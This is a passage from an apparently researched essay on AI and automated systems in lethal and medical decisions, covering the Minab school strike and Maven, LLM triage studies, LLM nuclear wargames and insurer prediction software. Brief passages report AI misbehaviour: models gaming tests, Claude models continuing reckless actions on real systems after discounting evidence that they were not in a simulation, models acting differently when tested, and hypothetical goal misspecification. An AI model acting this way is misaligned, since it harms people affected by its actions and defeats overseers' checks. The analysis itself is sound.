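One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women. If 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong and 10 of those are women, the check removes the 10 women and leaves 90 mistakes among 990 names. The error rate falls only from 10% to about 9%. Keating repeats +972's description of the officers as a "rubber stamp", the phrase Thurnher had used for oversight that fails.

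The error rate also doesn't measure most of the danger to civilians. According to +972, officers in the first weeks could accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one low-ranking militant, and the army often bombed such men at home. Commanders set that limit, so a program that marked only militants would still have contributed to those deaths.

The army denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. But officers can formally comply with such a rule in 20 seconds. Only the army's records could show how long the examinations took.

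One of the officers defended the program, telling +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about the scores, but grief and anger could still affect the people who chose the threshold and decided how many civilians they were willing to kill.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that staff called parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. One father left with his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

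The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security, describes the building's conversion as shown in satellite images. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school acquired three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The school also had a website. It was not a lawful target, though the base still was.

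The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Video and fragments point to Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to have used in this war, and a preliminary military inquiry found American forces probably responsible. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump blamed Iran in March, but later told Fox News that a mistake based on old intelligence was possible, though he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

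Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Bloomberg reported two and Just Security three, while the Associated Press could not verify a number. According to Just Security, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first strike, and the second hit that room. If that is right, investigators also need to find out whether anyone could have seen the result of the first strike in time to stop the others.

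Estimates of the deaths differ too. The Associated Press and CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, even give different figures from Iranian state media:

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a group that tracks conflicts | 157 people identified, 123 of them children; possibly up to 168 in all | Associated Press |
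| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children | Shalev |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren | Shalev |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |

Airwars has the best-supported minimum because it worked from the names of the dead. The last row may come from someone mistaking a total of 168 deaths for 168 children. Airwars identified 34 adults, so a count of 14 adults is certainly too low.

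### An outdated record becomes a target

The explanation of how the school got onto the target list depends mainly on anonymous officials. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late October, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted. The officials describe roughly this sequence:

1. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records listed the building as part of the naval base.
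2. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no connection to the main target database.
3. Analysts looked at the site several more times, but nobody updated the database.
4. Before the war, military staff put the site into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, along with other candidates.
5. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, and it stayed on the list that commanders approved.

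The second and third steps come from a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020. During the war in Syria, some target records were 10 or 20 years old. Like the Therac-25 operator who corrected "x" to "e", the analyst in 2019 entered the right information, but it never reached the part of the system that acted on it.

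CNN's sources told Cohen that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and called for staff to re-verify the information.

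A separate check of the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian deaths by about 90% over several years, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg's sources.

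### What Maven did

Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort through drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the current version, built by the company Palantir. The system combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can rank targets by importance, propose which unit should attack and with what weapon, and draw up a new target list from damage reports. An officer orders an attack by clicking through these steps on one screen.

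Maven had also included Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024, but reports disagree about Claude's role in the war. The Decoder states that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes an even smaller role, scanning and summarising documents.

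Maven was a human-in-the-loop system by any of these accounts, because people had to approve each strike. They had many to approve, as US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, defended such tools as a way for leaders to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

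That is a good reason for speed against a missile launcher that may drive away within the hour, but a poor one for speed against a building. The officers who received false missile warnings had only minutes because warheads might already have been in flight. The United States chose the day of the attack in Minab after weeks of planning, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). If an analyst needed two hours to compare a fixed site with recent images and search for it online, 50 analysts could check a thousand sites in a 40-hour week.

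Faster targeting also allows more strikes, so even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. If one in 500 listed sites has become civilian and nobody has updated the record, a campaign of 100 strikes will probably hit none of them, but a campaign of 13,000 would be expected to hit 26.

### Old data or too much trust in the software

In March 2026 Albergotti reported in Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame for the strike. His sources, who included former military officials, said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have prevented it. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 supports his argument, because it happened without anything like Maven,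 reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review described three failures that contributed to the strike: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Some users at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why they thought it would.

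Both accounts say people made the error years before Maven processed it, but they differ over whether the software made it harder to catch. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because its sources had taken part in a nearly complete review, while Albergotti's spoke less than three weeks after the strike. Bloomberg's account also describes what Skitka calls an error of omission. If nobody had built Maven to look for old records, its failure to flag the school was uninformative. Just Security suggests that such a system could give an inherited error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

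CNN's account of the warnings does not fit as well with Bloomberg's. Staff who trusted Maven to warn them would need a system that does so, or training that makes clear it doesn't. But if commanders set warnings aside, they might have set aside another one too. Both accounts could be true of different people, and the published evidence does not establish whether the staff who trusted Maven had seen the warnings that commanders bypassed.

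Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but a weaker one to the charge that users misunderstood what Maven checked, because a supplier can usually find out what its customers believe about its product and correct them.

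Former officials have criticised the people more than the program. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting doctrine. He said planners often receive outdated images and should treat them only as a starting point. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

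The military was also slow to learn from the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the relevant intelligence after a noteworthy attack, but by early July nobody had ordered it to do so, Cohen's sources said. They also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while others were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

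### Does it matter legally who made the mistake?

In its report A/HRC/63/61, published in September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and had attacked while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission did not need to decide how much the software was to blame, since on this view the state had a duty to the children to check the target properly, whether it relied on a person or a program to do so. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

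"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Lawfare), Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually describes fire not aimed at a particular military target, whereas these missiles apparently hit the building their planners had chosen and believed was military. The mission's finding therefore depends on treating a reckless failure to check the target as equivalent to not aiming at a military target.

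Just Security had expected a war crime to be hard to prove. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilian objects is a crime only if it is intentional, and the analysis found no sign that anyone in the chain knew the building was a school. It also considered command responsibility unlikely unless commanders had been specifically warned of the misclassification. CNN's sources describe warnings that the information was old, which is evidence of recklessness but does not show that commanders knew what the building was. Just Security thought a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic, because a prosecutor would need to prove only that a particular person neglected a duty they knew about or should have known about.

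### Using AI to check the targets

After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person.

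This is a sensible response to the failure in Minab, where the correct information was easy to find and nobody looked. The danger is that reviewers who know about the new check will look less carefully themselves. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian sites, and that people and software miss them independently of each other. The number left on the list is 20 × the share people miss × the share the software misses:

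| Caught by reviewers | Caught by software | Civilian sites left |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% (no automatic check) | 20 × 0.3 × 1 = 6 |
| 70% | 80% | 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| 20% (reviewers relax) | 80% | 20 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2 |
| 20% (reviewers relax) | 0% (software reads the same old records) | 20 × 0.8 × 1 = 16 |

In this example, a good automatic check would save lives even if it made people careless. The worst result comes from a check that people trust but that adds no new evidence, which resembles what Bloomberg's sources described in Minab. Whether the new features help therefore depends mostly on whether they use sources outside the target database.

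### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another case during the same war, AI itself produced the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report in the spring had wrongly placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The story relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

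Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were airborne when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. One source said it had "almost started a war".

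The second use of AI was probably more dangerous than it sounds, because officers are used to trusting a report in the official format, whereas a chatbot's answer looks like something that needs checking. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thought AI made it much easier for them to feel confident while knowing less about where their information came from.

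Officials had some advantages here that the planners of the Minab strike lacked. They were weighing one extraordinary claim about one ship, and a mistake could have meant fighting a nuclear power. The school was an ordinary entry on a list of a thousand. The officials could also still call off the boarding, whereas nobody could undo a missile strike. The case is weak evidence that human review works, because several people had accepted the report before anyone examined it, and Keating notes that it isn't clear how officials found the error. The public, like Petrov's superiors, learns of false reports that somebody caught or that caused visible harm, but perhaps not of others that people simply acted on.

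### Rules for autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone switches it on. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. It also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department chose not to define "appropriate" as a human in the loop because, it says, the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

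The definition does not cover what happened in Minab, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have given it and Maven only recommends targets. A programme can therefore comply with the directive's rules on autonomous weapons and still give officers more targets than they can examine.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a similar boundary. Klare reported in May 2026 that the military had barred Anthropic from providing services because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it. A supplier can prevent one kind of delegation by refusing to let its model choose and attack targets on its own. But this refusal did not keep Claude out of Maven, which recommended a school for attack, because people made the final decisions there. The Pentagon could reasonably object that elected governments, not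 companies, should decide how armed forces use lawful tools. That objection is stronger when the government also explains what went wrong when it used them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a well-known argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths, and he considered three candidates when a weapon that makes its own choices kills the wrong people:

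- The programmers may have warned buyers that it could make mistakes, and they could not predict this particular choice.
- The commander ordered the weapon into battle but did not choose the target, and could not control what it chose.
- The machine did choose, but nobody can punish it in a way that means anything, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to use such a weapon, because it would be unfair to blame either of the people and pointless to blame the machine. One objection is that a commander who knows a weapon sometimes errs is responsible for the risk of using it, as with artillery shells that may land off target. Sparrow replied that holding the commander responsible becomes less fair the more the weapon decides for itself. His reply is convincing if the weapon's mistakes are unforeseeable, but less so if tests have shown how often it errs, because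 the commander then knows roughly how many wrongful deaths to expect. Another argument against Sparrow is Kuflik's view that people who hand over a job remain answerable for reviewing how it is done.

People approved the target in Minab, so the question of whether a machine can be guilty doesn't arise, but everyone involved can blame someone else. The analyst recorded the change in 2019. The planners used the official database, and the military lawyers, if they reviewed the target, would have seen the same false label. Palantir supplied the software, not the data. An investigation could still identify who had a duty to check the site and who bypassed the warnings, but the public and the courts can act on its findings only if the Pentagon releases them.

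Armed forces are preparing to delegate more decisions to automated systems. Keating reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026 to oversee the military's use of drones and AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 but have disagreed about whether international rules should be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures, and Russia has resisted binding rules. Rules that covered only weapons that select and attack targets without human approval would not apply to systems like Lavender and Maven, because people approved their targets, however briefly.

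## Language models asked to judge matters of life and death

Most of the systems described so far could not understand a sentence. The Therac-25 took an "x" or an "e", MCAS took an angle, and the liver formula takes a list of numbers, so people first had to translate what they wanted into settings and scores. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts requests in ordinary language. If the invented county asked one to place its ambulances so that as few people as possible died, it would probably check how many cardiac arrests the village had before moving any of them. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much of Wiener's problem this removes. Tests in medicine and simulated wars also suggest that a model can understand what people want and still be wrong about the situation.

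### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a modern counterpart to The Monkey's Paw, a parable about a device called the Outcome Pump. Its user wants to rescue their mother from a burning building but asks only that she end up far from the building's centre, a wish that an explosion could grant. The device also has a Regret Button and is designed to avoid any future in which someone presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. This outcome scores very well by the device's rules because the button is never pressed.

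Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers spent years on the problem of specifying human values for a machine. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had shown part of this problem to be easier than they expected. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To build an AI that does good, people need a usable measure of how good any outcome is by human standards. They also need to make the AI act on that measure.
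2. MIRI's researchers expected both tasks to be hard, the first because human values are so complicated.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, in answers that anyone could read.
4. The first task is therefore easier than they expected, because a future machine could consult such a model.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone had solved the second task. Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated the danger with *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett predicted that AI systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like this one. A year later he said that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, rather than only understanding what the user meant.

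The best-known answer predates the models and comes from the 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI. Bensinger accepted that a superintelligent machine would understand exactly what people meant by a wish, but argued that its programmers would have to give it a goal before it was smart enough to tell them what they should have written. If they got the goal slightly wrong, the machine could later fully understand the mistake and still pursue the goal it had.

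Yudkowsky made the same point in the comments on Barnett's post, writing that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. In a 2024 comment on his own parable, he explained that the story was about how much information has to get into a machine's preferences. If human wishes took 13,333 yes-or-no answers to describe (his illustrative figure), a machine could predict every answer and still prefer something else.

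Another critic objected that a programmer could just as easily tell a machine to phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone would be slower than the machine and would lack the context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine's own thinking. This is a good reply to the complaint about context, but it does not explain why the machine would act on the answer.

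If Barnett is right, a model told to save lives will place the ambulances sensibly, and its remaining mistakes will resemble a person's. Bensinger's argument implies that if training has rewarded a low average response time, a powerful enough model could explain exactly why the villager will die and still move the ambulance. Some models already do something similar on a small scale when they game their tests while describing the trick in writing, but most ordinary use of language models fits Barnett's prediction better.

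The two sides disagree most about systems that don't exist yet. One respondent to Yudkowsky pointed out that no evidence from current models can refute his theory if the trouble starts only at a much higher level of ability. The respondent proposed that a model should count as evidence against him if it matches the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, carries out instructions as intended and lets people shut it down. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position in between. Present models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives, though a system can learn a concept without being motivated by it.

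### A panel of five doctors played by one model

Medicine offers the strongest evidence that language models can make good life-critical judgements. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and generalist doctors, who could look things up, did the same. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

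| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes the system as one language model playing five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests per round. The third looks for evidence against what the others currently believe, the fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

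One case involved a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and ordered a series of tests without finding the cause. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possible cause from the patient's stomach surgery and low fruit intake, then confirmed it with a vitamin C test. The arguing doctor is a sensible defence against fixing on a diagnosis too early, but it is weaker than a second opinion from a different person because any fact missing from the underlying model will be missing from all five roles.

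The comparison on the hardest cases somewhat favors the system because, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, hospitals would normally send such patients to specialists or a team, and the study included no specialists. The emergency cases are a fairer test of a generalist, and the system still scored 33 percentage points higher. Much of its ability came from the underlying models, so better models will probably raise its scores. By the standard Moor proposed in 1979, these results are evidence of competence, and a hospital would need a reason to ignore them.

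### What a simulated patient leaves out

In a simulated case, someone has already made the diagnosis and recorded the relevant facts. The simulated patient never forgets a symptom or stops answering questions partway through. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to real patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

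*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how 1,298 people in Britain handled medical scenarios as if they were at home. Some could consult one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they liked, mostly internet searches. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario directly. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the group without them.

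The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. When they missed it, this was often because the user had left something out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also missed many of the models' correct suggestions, which were mixed with wrong ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

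The experiment used older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), and newer ones may ask better questions. But its finding about testing methods should still apply to newer models. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human users with simulated ones, the models scored better, and the simulated results only weakly predicted the human ones, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would have missed most of the problem.

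*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients in Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of training provide much of the primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers a language model that commented on their notes as they wrote them. Experts rated these officers' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly than those of the other officers. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients, and the difference was not significant after statistical adjustment. Because failures were so rare, a modest benefit is still possible.

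The officers often departed from the model's advice, the opposite of what automation bias would produce. The researchers examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, and experts judged its advice definitely or mostly safe in 92% of them. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of the cases, and the experts considered most of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. A human in the loop can therefore also fail to follow good advice, but the advice was unsafe in 4% of the alerts, which is a reason to keep a human involved.

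### How urgently to see a doctor

When a chatbot advises the public, no person checks its advice first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to tell people how soon they need care, a judgement doctors call triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot on 60 short cases, each varied in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who plays down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four answers, from staying at home to going to an emergency department.

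In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the model recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. In an asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of respiratory failure, but then reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such mistakes in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice when a friend offered reassurance.

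The chatbot's crisis warning was also erratic. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a link to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The results had no bearing on the danger, and a user could not have guessed that adding them would remove the warning.

The 52% figure needs care, because all 64 emergency responses came from four cases covering two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same four cases to six other models and changed the form of the question and answer:

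| Question | Answer | Rated less urgent than an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's wording | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's wording | One of four letters only | 21% |

The free-text answers looked worst partly because of how the researchers had to score them. A typical reply to the diabetic patient advised checking blood sugar now, seeing a doctor today, and going to the emergency department if the reading was high or the patient couldn't take one. That is a reasonable start to a conversation, but the scoring allowed no second turn, so the reply counted as a missed emergency. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study about whether the asthma case was an emergency.

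So 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. But the replication does not show that the chatbots are safe. It did not test ChatGPT Health, and the asthma patient who reported only symptoms usually got a less urgent rating in every format. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

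Patients cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to decide which advice to doubt. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which chatbots underrated a psychiatric emergency and reported high confidence every time.

Unlike the Outcome Pump, these chatbots correctly identified the patient's goal of staying alive and gave advice meant to serve it. Their errors came from missing facts or from misjudging how quickly an illness can worsen. Barnett could fairly say that human doctors make the same kinds of mistake, but a popular chatbot may repeat a mistake with millions of people, far more than any one doctor treats.

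### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers can compare a model's medical answer with a diagnosis, but they have nothing comparable for a nuclear war, so they have gone back to having machines play war games, the method Wiener worried about.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one of them.

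These models are now obsolete, and better ones have not proved more peaceful. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the one announced. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

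At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, usually on the battlefield, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none surrendered or made even a small concession. They reasoned skilfully about deception and credibility, so simple confusion doesn't explain these results. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced defeat at a deadline.

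The deadline result is an example of Wiener's nominal victory on points. When a game ends on a fixed turn, later events don't affect who wins, so a player who is about to lose has little reason to hold back. A real president would still have to govern the country afterwards. The model's play may reflect the rules of the game rather than a failure to understand this difference.

### Does a game show what a model would do with real authority?

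There are good reasons to doubt that a model's choices in a war game predict what it would do in a real crisis. A model that plays a national leader is partly continuing a story, and its training data includes many stories in which crises escalate. No one dies in the game, and the instructions encourage the player to win. Similarly, a person who launches missiles in a board game reveals nothing about how they would act in a real war.

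Models can also be poor substitutes for human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the decisions of language models with those of more than a hundred national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on many decisions. But describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths hardly changed how the models played, which suggests that the models were not really representing different people.

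The games are better evidence of how models would advise people than of whether models would launch missiles. Current rules keep the launch decision with people but let AI systems inform it. An officer who asked a model for options in a real crisis would type in a description of two rivals, their forces and a deadline, much like the text that Payne's models received. If the model never proposes a concession, the officer may not see one among the options. Developers could test for this by asking models for advice on past crises that ended in compromise, though the models' training data will include how those crises ended.

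It is tempting to add that a model would be more careful if it knew the crisis was real. Models do sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues note. But this offers safety only if a model can reliably tell an exercise from reality. Suppose, for illustration, that one uses nuclear weapons in 90% of exercises and never in a crisis it believes to be real, but mistakes one real crisis in 200 for an exercise:

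1/200 × 0.9 = 0.0045, or about one real crisis in 220

Mistakes of this kind have already happened in a different setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that were told they were in a simulation when their actions were reaching real outside systems. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued the task.

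Bensinger's argument doesn't quite describe these incidents, because the models were not following a badly worded goal. Their ability to understand ordinary language didn't help much either. Their operators had given them a false picture of the situation, and they persisted when the evidence began to contradict it. Either problem alone would have been less dangerous. A model with the same false picture could have stopped to check, and a persistent model with an accurate one would have been told that it was affecting real people.

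NORAD's officers faced the reverse problem in 1979, but they could check the exercise on their screens against data from satellites and radars. A language model that gets all its information from one operator has no independent source to check it against, so whoever gives the model authority has to provide one and make the model stop when the two sources disagree.

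## Laws that require a human to decide, and whether the human does

Legislators who worry about automated decisions usually require a person to make the final decision. How much this protects anyone depends on what that person knows, how much time they have, and what happens to them if they disagree with the machine. American health insurance is a useful test case because a lawsuit has made one insurer explain how its staff work with a prediction program.

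### From an estimated stay to the end of payment

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. After a serious illness or injury, many patients spend weeks recovering in a skilled nursing facility. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*. Insurers therefore have a strong financial reason to keep stays short. They also have a legitimate reason, since a patient who could recover at home gains little from extra weeks in an institution.

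nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* says it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then produces an estimated length of stay and a target date for discharge.

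Suppose five similar patients stayed 10, 12, 14, 18 and 36 days, an average of 18. The average is a useful forecast because it helps the facility plan roughly when to order a walking frame and arrange a nurse at home. But nobody can tell from it which of the five the next patient will resemble, and a rule that ended payment at 18 days would cut off the fifth patient halfway through her recovery.

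The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth turned the forecast into such a rule. Citing an investigation by the news site STAT, they say the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projections and disciplined or fired staff who departed from them. For an 18-day estimate, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, she could keep one patient longer only by sending others home sooner. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

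Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. His injuries kept him from starting physical therapy until July. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July and stopped on 20 July, writing that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary", although his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and paralysis. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later. Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, went home after losing her coverage, fell three days later and was in hospital with a brain haemorrhage within a week. No court has decided whether the company caused any of this. The complaint's account of Lokken's care doesn't include nH Predict's estimate for him.

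### What the 90% figure measures

The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that the company knew its model had "a 90% error rate", a figure that has spread widely online. They base it on their belief that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time. It therefore doesn't measure how far nH Predict's estimates were from the time patients needed, or what share of all denials were wrong.

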